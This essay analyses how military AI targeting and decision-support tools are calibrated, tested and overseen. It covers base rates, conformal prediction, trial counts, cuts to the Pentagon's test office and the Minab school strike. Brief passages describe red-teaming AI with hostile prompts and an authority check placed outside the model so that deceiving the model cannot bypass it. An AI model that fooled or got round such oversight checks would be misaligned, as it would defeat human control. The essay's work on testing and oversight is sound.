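Suppose a detector flags 90% of hostile vehicles and 5% of harmless ones. An officer might conclude that a flagged vehicle is very probably hostile. In fact the answer depends on the base rate, the share of vehicles in the area that are hostile to begin with. If h is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(hostile | flag) = 0.90h / (0.90h + 0.05(1 − h))

The calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 vehicles:

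| | 1% hostile | 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 90 of 100 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Harmless vehicles flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile | 90 / 585, about 15% | 4,500 / 4,750, about 95% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in a city where 1% of vehicles are hostile, more than five in six of the vehicles it flags are harmless.

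A confidence score calibrated on a test set can mislead when targets are rarer in the field than they were in the test. If half the vehicles in the test set were launchers, a calibrated score of 95% meant odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle was a launcher. Where only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the same score corresponds to odds of 19 to 99, or about 16%, even if launchers and lorries look exactly as they did in the test. Staff can correct the score if they know what share of local vehicles are launchers, but in wartime they may have only a rough guess.

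The base rate also changes during a campaign. With 1,000 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, a flag from this detector is right two times in three. Once the attackers have destroyed 900 launchers and left the other vehicles alone, a flag is right only one time in six. Because the software has not changed, officers who learned to trust it in the first week may see no reason to stop.

### Unfamiliar scenes, shared sources and short lists

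Confidence scores can stay high outside the operating envelope. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany, taken from research on finding flooded buildings. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in the other two places, where the landscape is very different. Operators cannot always see that performance has dropped, and the softmax formula has no term that lowers a score when the scene is new.

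A model's confidence score also doesn't account for errors in its inputs. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, software that ranks targets and software that summarises the file may both report 90% confidence that it is one, and the second score is then no further evidence that the listing is correct.

Using models from several companies only partly solves this. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) put 41 questions about a document collection to models from six companies and found that they tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional correction of the grading, where zero would mean no relation.

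Commanders usually see the top of a ranked list, where scores can be too high even if they are correct on average. Suppose each of 100 vehicles has a 60% chance of being a launcher, but glare and shadow scatter the scores between 40% and 80%. The average score is still 60%, but the ten vehicles at the top of the list have scores near 80%, and only about six of them are launchers. A system calibrated in every band would not have this problem, but testers often have the fewest cases in the top band.

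Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, studied a similar situation in mathematics. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 unsolved problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They dropped 13 that were already solved or badly posed. On the other 87, the model's average stated chance was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between stated chances and actual success rates, was 51 percentage points.

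The model's confidence scores were more useful for ranking unsolved mathematics problems than for estimating its chance of solving each one. AUROC was 71%, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. The exact figures may not carry over to satellite imagery, because the task is very different and some of the problems were related. Scores like these could still be good enough for cueing a sensor, but not for confirming a target.

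### How well calibrated are current language models?

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 very hard questions from academic experts, and testers ask each model for an answer and a confidence. In August 2025 the most accurate model on its leaderboard got 25% right, with a calibration error of 50 points. Calibration errors across the leaderboard ranged from 34 to 89 points. In Scale AI's figures for February 2026, reproduced on Kris Yotam's wiki, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% right, but its calibration error was also 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right, with an error of 46. The exam probably overstates how poorly calibrated models are in ordinary use, because its organisers admitted only questions that several leading models had already got wrong.

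ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some needed spatial reasoning or precise calculation. Others asked for an exact word from a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Opus 4.6 got 76% right with an ECE of 7 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 83% right with 9 points. The worst result came from another recent Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 55% and 34 points. One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, managed 70.5% and 5 points.

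The same two models had calibration errors of 46 and 50 points on one test and 7 and 9 on the other. The two tests calculate the error differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A model's calibration seems to depend on the kind of task, so a vendor's figure from one test is weak evidence of the model's calibration on another.

Sánchez's test is the closest of these to staff work. Models searched a synthetic collection of financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with those files buried among others. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more:

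| Documents | Model | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant files only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 83% |
| Buried among others | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 81% |
| Relevant files only | Claude Fable 5 | 94.5% | 95% |
| Buried among others | Claude Fable 5 | 93.5% | 89% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the relevant files, all 123 of its answers fell in this top band, so its confidence could not help anyone find the 21 wrong ones. The true gap may be smaller than the table shows, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, according to an audit by Sánchez, the only author.

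Other studies point both ways:

- On Brazilian university entrance exams, models' high-confidence answers were right more than 90% of the time, according to *Alvorada-Bench* (2025).
- *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested the hypothesis that a purpose-built decision model would be better calibrated than 19 language models. It was better than 16 of them, but three Claude models did better on stated confidence alone.
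- Six leading models tried to identify which answer a 17-year-old had written in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). For five of them, stated confidence either carried no information about correctness or pointed the wrong way.
- Small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). This would matter to a unit that wants a model small enough to run without a network connection.

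None of these tests used military imagery or intelligence reports, so an army would have to measure calibration on its own tasks.

### Remedies and their assumptions

#### Recalibration

Testers can use temperature scaling to correct scores that are consistently too high. They divide the raw numbers by a constant T before applying the softmax, and choose T so that the scores match how often the model is right on labelled data it has not trained on. With T = 2, the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "launcher" falls from 94% to 74%, while the order of the labels stays the same.

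The correction holds only while new cases resemble the data used to fit it, and it can leave large errors in particular groups of cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that temperature scaling repaired overall calibration for a family of text classifiers, but one Portuguese classifier in that family had an ECE of 4.5 points overall and 31 points on items about dates and times. A target-recognition model could likewise be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident about ambulances.

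#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, say 95%. Testers take, for example, 99 labelled cases and note the score the model gave the true label in each. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and use the 95th as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 12%, the system lists every label that scores at least 12%, so a vehicle with 70% for "launcher", 22% for "fuel lorry" and 8% for "bus" appears as "launcher or fuel lorry".

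If the new vehicle comes from the same mix of cases as the 99, its true label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it falls within the cutoff at least 95% of the time. The method requires no knowledge of how the model works, which makes it attractive for software that an army buys but cannot inspect.

But the guarantee no longer holds when the mix changes, and it is only an average across all vehicles. If 1% of vehicles are launchers, a system could leave "launcher" off the list for every real launcher and still be right 99% of the time. The 95% also does not apply separately to vehicles listed only as "launcher". A 5% error rate across 10,000 vehicles allows 500 errors, many of which could be among the few vehicles that staff nominate for attack. Testers can set a separate cut-off for each label to protect against missed launchers, but they need enough examples of each, and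 images of rare enemy equipment may be hard to get.

#### Out-of-distribution warnings

Software can compare a new input with the data used to train or test the model and warn the user when the two differ too much. This might catch a snowy forest if all the test images showed desert. The check will miss problems that do not appear in the input. For example, an old database entry can look like a current one, and a change in the base rate leaves each picture unchanged. A strict setting also produces more false warnings, which staff may learn to ignore.

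#### Abstention

A system can decline to answer when its confidence score is too low. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, rewards this in a test that gives one point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for no answer. Under that rule, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. To match a 95% threshold for strikes, the test would have to deduct 19 points for a wrong answer. A high rank on a test that weights right and wrong answers equally is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain when a commander would want it to.

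Error rates can also mislead. In the September 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest "hallucination rate", 1%. The company calculates this rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, so a model that declines almost everything does well. Armies should ask for the share of cases a system answers along with its error rate. They also need people with time to handle the cases it declines, which are likely to be the hardest. None of the six models in Sánchez's test declined to answer, although the scoring did not reward declining.

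### Oktenli's proposal

In *Military AI*, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli imagines an operator who has seconds to judge a recommended engagement with a confidence score of 87%. The screen looks the same whether or not testers have validated the system for that situation. Oktenli proposes that a score should appear only with the conditions under which it is valid and a check on whether the current case meets them. If the case does not meet them, or if calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, the system's authority to act on its own should automatically shrink and the decision should pass to a human.

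The evidence on calibration supports the display half of the proposal. A useful label might read: "Launcher, 87%. In tests, right 81% of the time at this score, on daytime desert images where one vehicle in ten was a launcher. This image: snow." Competent testers should already have most of this information, so adding the label would take little extra work. Choosing which conditions to list is harder, because software can check for snow but cannot easily check how many vehicles in the district are hostile or whether a database entry is out of date. A label that listed only the conditions software can check might give false reassurance about the rest.

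Oktenli has developed the authority half mainly for autonomous systems. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues for a check outside the AI model, so that an enemy who deceives the model cannot bypass it. The system would pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation did not arrive. His technical report *HMAA* (2026) describes a method that computes an authority value between 0 and 1 from operator quality, confidence in the context, environmental threat and trust in the sensors, and then assigns one of five tiers. So far the method has been tested in simulations and on ten fixed test cases, with formal proof and tests on real hardware left for later. Oktenli (2026) adds 250 simulation runs of a drone version. Simulations can show that the method behaves as designed, but not that its inputs are accurate, and "confidence in the context"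 needs calibrating just as much as the original 87% did.

Decision-support software has no authority to fire, so the idea needs adapting. A sensible version would restrict what staff may use an output for. An identification made under validated conditions could count as evidence for a strike, while any other could only be used to direct a sensor to take another look. This would tie permission to the harm a mistake could do, but an enemy who learned the limits could use smoke or unusual paint to push vehicles outside them and deprive the staff of the tool. Defaulting to inaction is also risky when the target is a launcher about to fire.

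## How much testing shows that a system is competent for a task?

The number of tests needed to show that a system is competent depends on what failure rate an army can accept and how much conditions vary. Roughly 300 independent trials without a failure support the claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time, and roughly 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1%. Both claims apply only to cases like those tested. Armed forces rarely have thousands of realistic cases with known answers. In 2025, the US also cut most of the staff of the office that independently judges its weapons tests.

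### What a competence claim contains

As well as naming a task, a standard and the conditions, a competence claim for a decision-support system should set a limit for each type of error and include a comparison with staff who work without the tool. Here is an invented claim for software that helps analysts decide where to send a drone:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Mark mobile missile launchers in satellite images so that analysts can send a drone to look |
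| Conditions | Clear daylight, open desert, images less than a day old, about one vehicle in 100 a launcher, one named version of the software |
| Missed launchers | At most 10 in 100 |
| False alarms | At most one per 100 other vehicles |
| Comparison | In an hour, analysts with the tool find more launchers than analysts without it |

Suppose the software barely meets this standard on 10,000 vehicles. It finds 90 of the 100 launchers and raises 99 false alarms among the other 9,900 vehicles. Its accuracy, the share of all vehicles it labels correctly, is 98.9%. A program that labelled every vehicle harmless would find no launchers, yet a buyer who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose it because its accuracy would be 99%.

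The conditions in the claim define the operating envelope. Snowy images, new versions of the software, and districts where launchers are much rarer therefore fall outside it.

An error rate means little without a comparison to unaided staff. Software that misses 15% of launchers is an improvement if tired analysts miss 40%. Software that is worse than an analyst on any single image can still help if it searches thousands of images that nobody has time to open. CSET recommends judging the person and the machine as a single system, so the fairest test gives two similar groups the same work and deadline but gives only one group the tool.

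### Maven's accuracy figures

The best-known accuracy figures for a military AI system lack most of these details. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Military Times, citing Pentagon data published in a 2024 Bloomberg report, adds that the rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, attributes the 60% and 84% figures to evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps and also dates them to 2024, so both accounts probably describe the same tests. The conditions that produced the lowest figure are somewhat uncertain. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, links "below 30%" to desert terrain, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and lists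 snow, dense foliage and decoys as further problems.

A commander can learn little from a 60% average about how well Maven will do on a particular day. If a quarter of the test images showed bad conditions and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 70% of the rest right. If half the images showed bad conditions, it must have got 90% of the rest right. The same average could therefore describe a tool that is mediocre in clear weather or one that is very good, and either could be nearly useless in fog. The published figures also don't separate missed objects from wrong labels.

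Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that about a week after Maven's first combat trials, in late 2017, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. The 2024 results don't show that Maven later got worse, because the 80% figure came from drone video and nobody has shown that the 2024 tests used the same objects, images or scoring.

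Military Times also describes an experimental Air Force targeting system from 2021 that was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The system was operating outside the conditions it could handle reliably, and its confidence scores did not reflect this.

All these figures describe past performance. According to War on the Rocks, the 2024 results are the most recent public test data, and the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking to show whether the gap between Maven and analysts has since closed, widened or reversed. In November 2026, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reported no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not alone show that the software caused it, because campaigns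 differ in size and place. But those who claim that Maven made strikes more accurate have not published a measurement to support the claim.

### The arithmetic of clean trials

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one reveals nothing about the next. The chance that the system passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen n clean trials can ask how high p could be before such a run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the p that satisfies

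(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time or more has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials (0.99^300 is 4.9%). The bound does not mean that this particular system is 95% likely to have a failure rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on how good such systems usually are.

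Failures raise the number of trials needed:

| Failures seen | Trials to support "below 5%" | "below 1%" | "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 125 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 210 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

An army that wants identifications to be right 95% of the time could thus support that claim with about 60 error-free trials for one set of conditions, which is manageable. But an army that plans a thousand strikes a day may find even a 1% error rate too high, and would then need thousands of trials.

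Developers usually respond to a failure by fixing the model. The fixed model is a new system, so its count of successful trials restarts at zero. Testers also need new cases, because the developers may have fitted the fix to the old ones. Repeating a test until the system passes, without disclosing the failed runs, is worse. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials with no failures, but if the vendor can run the test 14 times and report only the best run, the chance of at least one run with no failures is 51%.

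#### Trials that are not independent

Three hundred images of 30 vehicles, ten of each, are not 300 independent trials. If the software recognises a particular lorry in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the effective number of trials:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of images per vehicle, and r measures how closely results for the same vehicle agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, 300 images provide as much evidence as about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.5%. With r = 1, they provide as much evidence as 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. Testers who have seen no failures cannot estimate r from their results, so they have to assume a value or photograph more vehicles.

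#### Trials that do not resemble the war

Suppose a system completes 300 trials without failure, 290 in sunny desert and ten in snow. The overall bound of 1% is valid only where about one case in thirty involves snow. For snow alone, ten trials without failure leave failure rates of up to 26% possible. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30% because it is less exact for small n.) A unit that moves to a northern winter should plan for a failure rate of up to 26%.

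Testing every combination of conditions separately can take thousands of trials. Four types of terrain, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 36 combinations, so running 300 trials of each takes 10,800. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, promotes a method called design of experiments. Testers vary several conditions at once in a planned pattern, then use a statistical model to estimate the effect of each. This needs far fewer trials, but it relies on assumptions about how the effects combine. If snow and dusk are each harmless but together make the software fail, a plan that tests few combinations can miss the problem.

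Comparing the system with staff also takes many test cases. If analysts are right 84% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time, testers need about 500 cases each for the analysts and the system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both on the same cases can reduce that number.

### What makes military testing hard

This arithmetic depends on testers knowing the right answer for every trial. On a test range they usually do, because they parked the vehicles themselves, though DOT&E wants better instruments to reconstruct where everything was. After a real strike, the best evidence of what the target was may lie under rubble in enemy territory. Staff also learn more about the sites they bombed than about sites the system never flagged, so missed targets tend to go uncounted. Records may not even show which strikes were planned with AI support. US Central Command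 told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether a 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq was one of them.

Rare cases are hard to test even before a war starts. An army may have plenty of footage of its own lorries but only ten pictures of a new enemy launcher. DOT&E reports that intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for operational tests of recent Navy programmes in shipboard electronic warfare. It asks test ranges to build replicas of enemy vehicles with accurate reflectivity and coatings, and to include the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. Replicas can supply the missing cases, but any errors in the intelligence about the original vehicles will carry over into the test.

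A system's failure rate can also change when the enemy chooses the cases it faces. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Suppose one test vehicle in a thousand has a painted tarpaulin that fools the software. This weakness will hardly affect the test result, but once the enemy discovers it, they will put the same kind of tarpaulin on every launcher.

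Secrecy limits who can run a test and who can learn from it. The images that most resemble a coming war are often classified, so developers without clearance can't study the failures. But publishing the images would let vendors train their models on the answers. Through a project called Mystic Depot, the Pentagon and the US intelligence director's office are asking companies for ways to build hard-to-game benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*.

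Finally, it is easier to test one component than a whole headquarters. Maven's published figures cover only the identification of objects, which is one part of a recommendation. Suppose a recommendation also needs a current database entry and an accurate summary, and the three parts are right 98%, 97% and 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one error makes the recommendation wrong, it is right only about 90% of the time. The people who review it may catch some of these errors or add their own, so testing the software alone can't show that the whole system is competent. In its March 2026 announcement for Mystic Depot, the Pentagon sought a test system that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, including under simulated stress and with failing networks (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*).

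### Exercises, simulation, red-teaming and trial use

Exercises can show whether staff, software and radios work together. Army Times reports at least ten rounds of Scarlet Dragon, the exercises used to develop the Maven Smart System. Ten rounds are enough to reveal a confusing screen or late messages, but far too few to estimate the rate of a rare failure of the whole command post, however many images the staff looked at in each round. The targets may also be too easy, as with the decommissioned tank that OODA Loop describes, which had no crew trying to hide it.

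Simulation can supply the thousands of test runs that live testing cannot. DOT&E considers live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and wants simulation to extend it, provided that testers keep checking the simulator against physical tests. Without those checks, even a large number of runs is weak evidence. If the simulated fog is too thin, 3,000 runs without a failure all share that error. A small live test can reveal the problem. If the simulator predicts that the software will find 95% of vehicles in fog, but the software finds only 12 out of 20 on the range, the simulator is wrong.

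In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. The Mystic Depot announcement calls for an automated version that feeds hostile prompts and known attack patterns to the AI. Red teams pick the hardest cases they can think of, so their results don't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, and the 3/n rule does not apply. Red-teaming is valuable because an army can learn from a single reliable trick, such as the tarpaulin, what to fix or which conditions to exclude. If a red team finds nothing, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked time or skill.

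Trial use beside current staff comes closest to testing a full competence claim. The staff work as before while the software processes the same live intelligence, and nobody acts on its outputs. Testers later compare its findings with those of the unaided staff. The method uses real sensors and the real share of hostile vehicles, but someone still has to establish who was right when the software and staff disagree. And because the staff never see the outputs, the trial can't show how the tool would change their decisions. An army could study that next by giving staff the tool for a random half of their low-risk tasks, such as directing drones.

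A sensible programme would combine all four methods, and most of the cost would be for people's time. Software can process 3,000 prepared images overnight, but if an officer must spend 15 minutes on each case in a trial, 3,000 cases take 750 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work for a team of four.

### Readiness scales

Armed forces often summarise test evidence as a Technology Readiness Level, from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model could reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

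Browne and Bailey's AI Readiness Framework adds five criteria. Alignment means that the system's behaviour fits the commander's goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. Justified confidence means that there is test evidence that the system works reliably, including under stress. Governance covers oversight, control of model versions and monitoring after deployment. Data readiness means that the training and test data match the mission, and human readiness means that users have the training and procedures they need. A system has to reach a minimum standard on all five, although in an urgent case commanders could deploy it with a known shortfall. They want an independent team to do the assessment.

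The framework is a good list of questions. A drone model trained only on summer images would score low on data readiness for winter operations, a gap that the older scale could easily miss. But Browne and Bailey set no numerical pass marks. They accept that an AI system may need thousands of test cases but leave the number to the assessor. For example, they suggest that a system could pass on alignment if "extensive testing" shows no violation of certain constraints. An assessor could call either 50 or 5,000 trials extensive, but 50 trials without a violation would leave violation rates of up to 6% possible, while 5,000 would leave rates of up to 0.06%. They also argue that the framework is feasible because suitable tools exist, but they don't support this with a trial on a fielded system.

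Attaching a competence claim to each criterion, with its number of trials and upper bound, could fill these gaps. The result should apply to one use in one set of conditions. If an army gives a product such as Maven a single readiness level, commanders won't know which tasks and conditions it covers, which is the same problem they face with the 60% figure.

### Independent testing in the United States since 2025

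Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, lists posts that add up to 89 before the cut, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026 in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). With 45 posts, the office was still about 49% smaller than before if it started with 89, or 64% smaller if it started with 126.

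DOT&E's workload fell by less than its staff. The list of programmes it oversees shrank from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, often in fields they did not know well. The cut also removed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and for about two months staff had no access to the central store of test data, as lawmakers complained in an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. GAO found that weapons are more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify one that had.

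Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year. He later defended his wider acquisition reforms by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, because troops who wait years for a useful tool also face danger. Fast fielding could produce better evidence than a test range if units tried new tools alongside their existing staff and reported the results. DOT&E plans to use data from contractors' tests and early operational use. But someone independent has to check such data, and DOT&E writes that the test workforce needs more expertise in software and data analysis to quantify the risks of AI-enabled systems. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by the end of July 2026.

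The Pentagon's other candidate for this work is the Responsible AI Division of its Chief Digital and AI Office. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a later GAO audit reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon had 378 recorded AI uses that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. When GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the department. Still, without monitoring after deployment, an army won't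 notice when conditions move outside a system's operating envelope.

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale this requires, and that the department relies on vendors' benchmarks. Thirty days may be enough to run a new model through thousands of stored cases, if the department has such a collection and has kept it secret from vendors. It is hardly enough time to recruit officers, run the 750 hours of staff trials, check the answers and repeat the work after a failure.

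## Can a well-tested system still recommend the wrong target?

A model can process a target record exactly as its testers intended and still recommend striking a school, if the record lists the school as a naval base. Something similar seems to have happened before the US strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public account of the causes comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously.

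### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. A wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A 2018 image in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The article draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

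In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. A CNN source also said that a surveillance tool had picked up the changes but nobody had updated the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This may be the same discovery as the analyst's.

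Staff reviewed the building several times and never corrected the entry. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns (Kaine, 2026). Nobody has said publicly what the reviewers looked at. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If that is right, it dated from about 2019, after the wall and the playground had appeared. Old imagery alone would then not explain the mistake, because a careful look at it could have revealed the school.

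In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officers at US Central Command created the coordinates for Minab from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary finding reported by The New York Times (2026). Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

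Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

Two further checks could have brought in new reviewers. One was vetting by the intelligence agencies, which is optional. It remains unclear whether Central Command asked for it, although a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for first-day strikes. Vetting is meant for doubtful cases, and an entry that simply lists a Guard naval facility would not look like one unless someone treated its age as a reason for doubt. The other check was a review by specialists in civilian harm, which was routine but not mandatory. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team of these specialists from ten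 people to one, and no member of the team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised concerns.

### Casualties and findings so far

Airwars spent months verifying names and identified 157 dead, 123 of them children. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian officials told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which the Associated Press reports as the total but CNN reports as the number of children, in addition to 14 adults. Airwars' count is the best documented, and the prosecutor's is very close to it.

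In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation into the school strike, led by a general from outside Central Command (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026)). The findings reached Central Command in April. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, by early July nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. One US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. In October Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the midterm elections, sources told The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 22 November 72news.ru (2026), relaying The Atlantic, still described the causes as undisclosed.

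In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That fits poorly with the other accounts. A bad tip about a person would need a different remedy from an old entry about a building, and the Pentagon's report might show which failure occurred.

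The physical evidence for a US strike on a working school is strong, and several groups of officials agree that outdated target data contributed. The claims that warnings were bypassed and that Maven recommended the target come from anonymous sources. It remains unknown who approved the target and what that person had read.

### How much did AI contribute?

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used AI, including Maven, "to identify" the school as a target. Officials' statements since then suggest that people had classified the building as military years earlier, and that Maven helped turn that classification into a recommendation for the first day. No public evidence shows that a model misidentified the school as a base from an image. It is also unclear whether Claude, the language model in Maven at the time, had anything to do with this target.

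*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military officials, who blamed people for the error. They said the compound was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Klare reports that officials told the New York Times much the same in March. The officials are probably right about where the error began. But both accounts came before September, when officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

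Palantir answers that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir could be right about its contract, and the staff could still have been relying on a function the software did not have. Testing Maven against its specification would not have exposed this misunderstanding, because it was about what the specification covered.

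The reports also leave unclear whether the age warnings appeared in Maven. The New Arab says the warnings were part of the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which it does not name. If that platform was Maven, staff were right to expect a flag, and the failure was that commanders overrode it. If it was a different system, the warnings may have been lost before the target reached Maven's users. Better software might help in the second case but would do little in the first.

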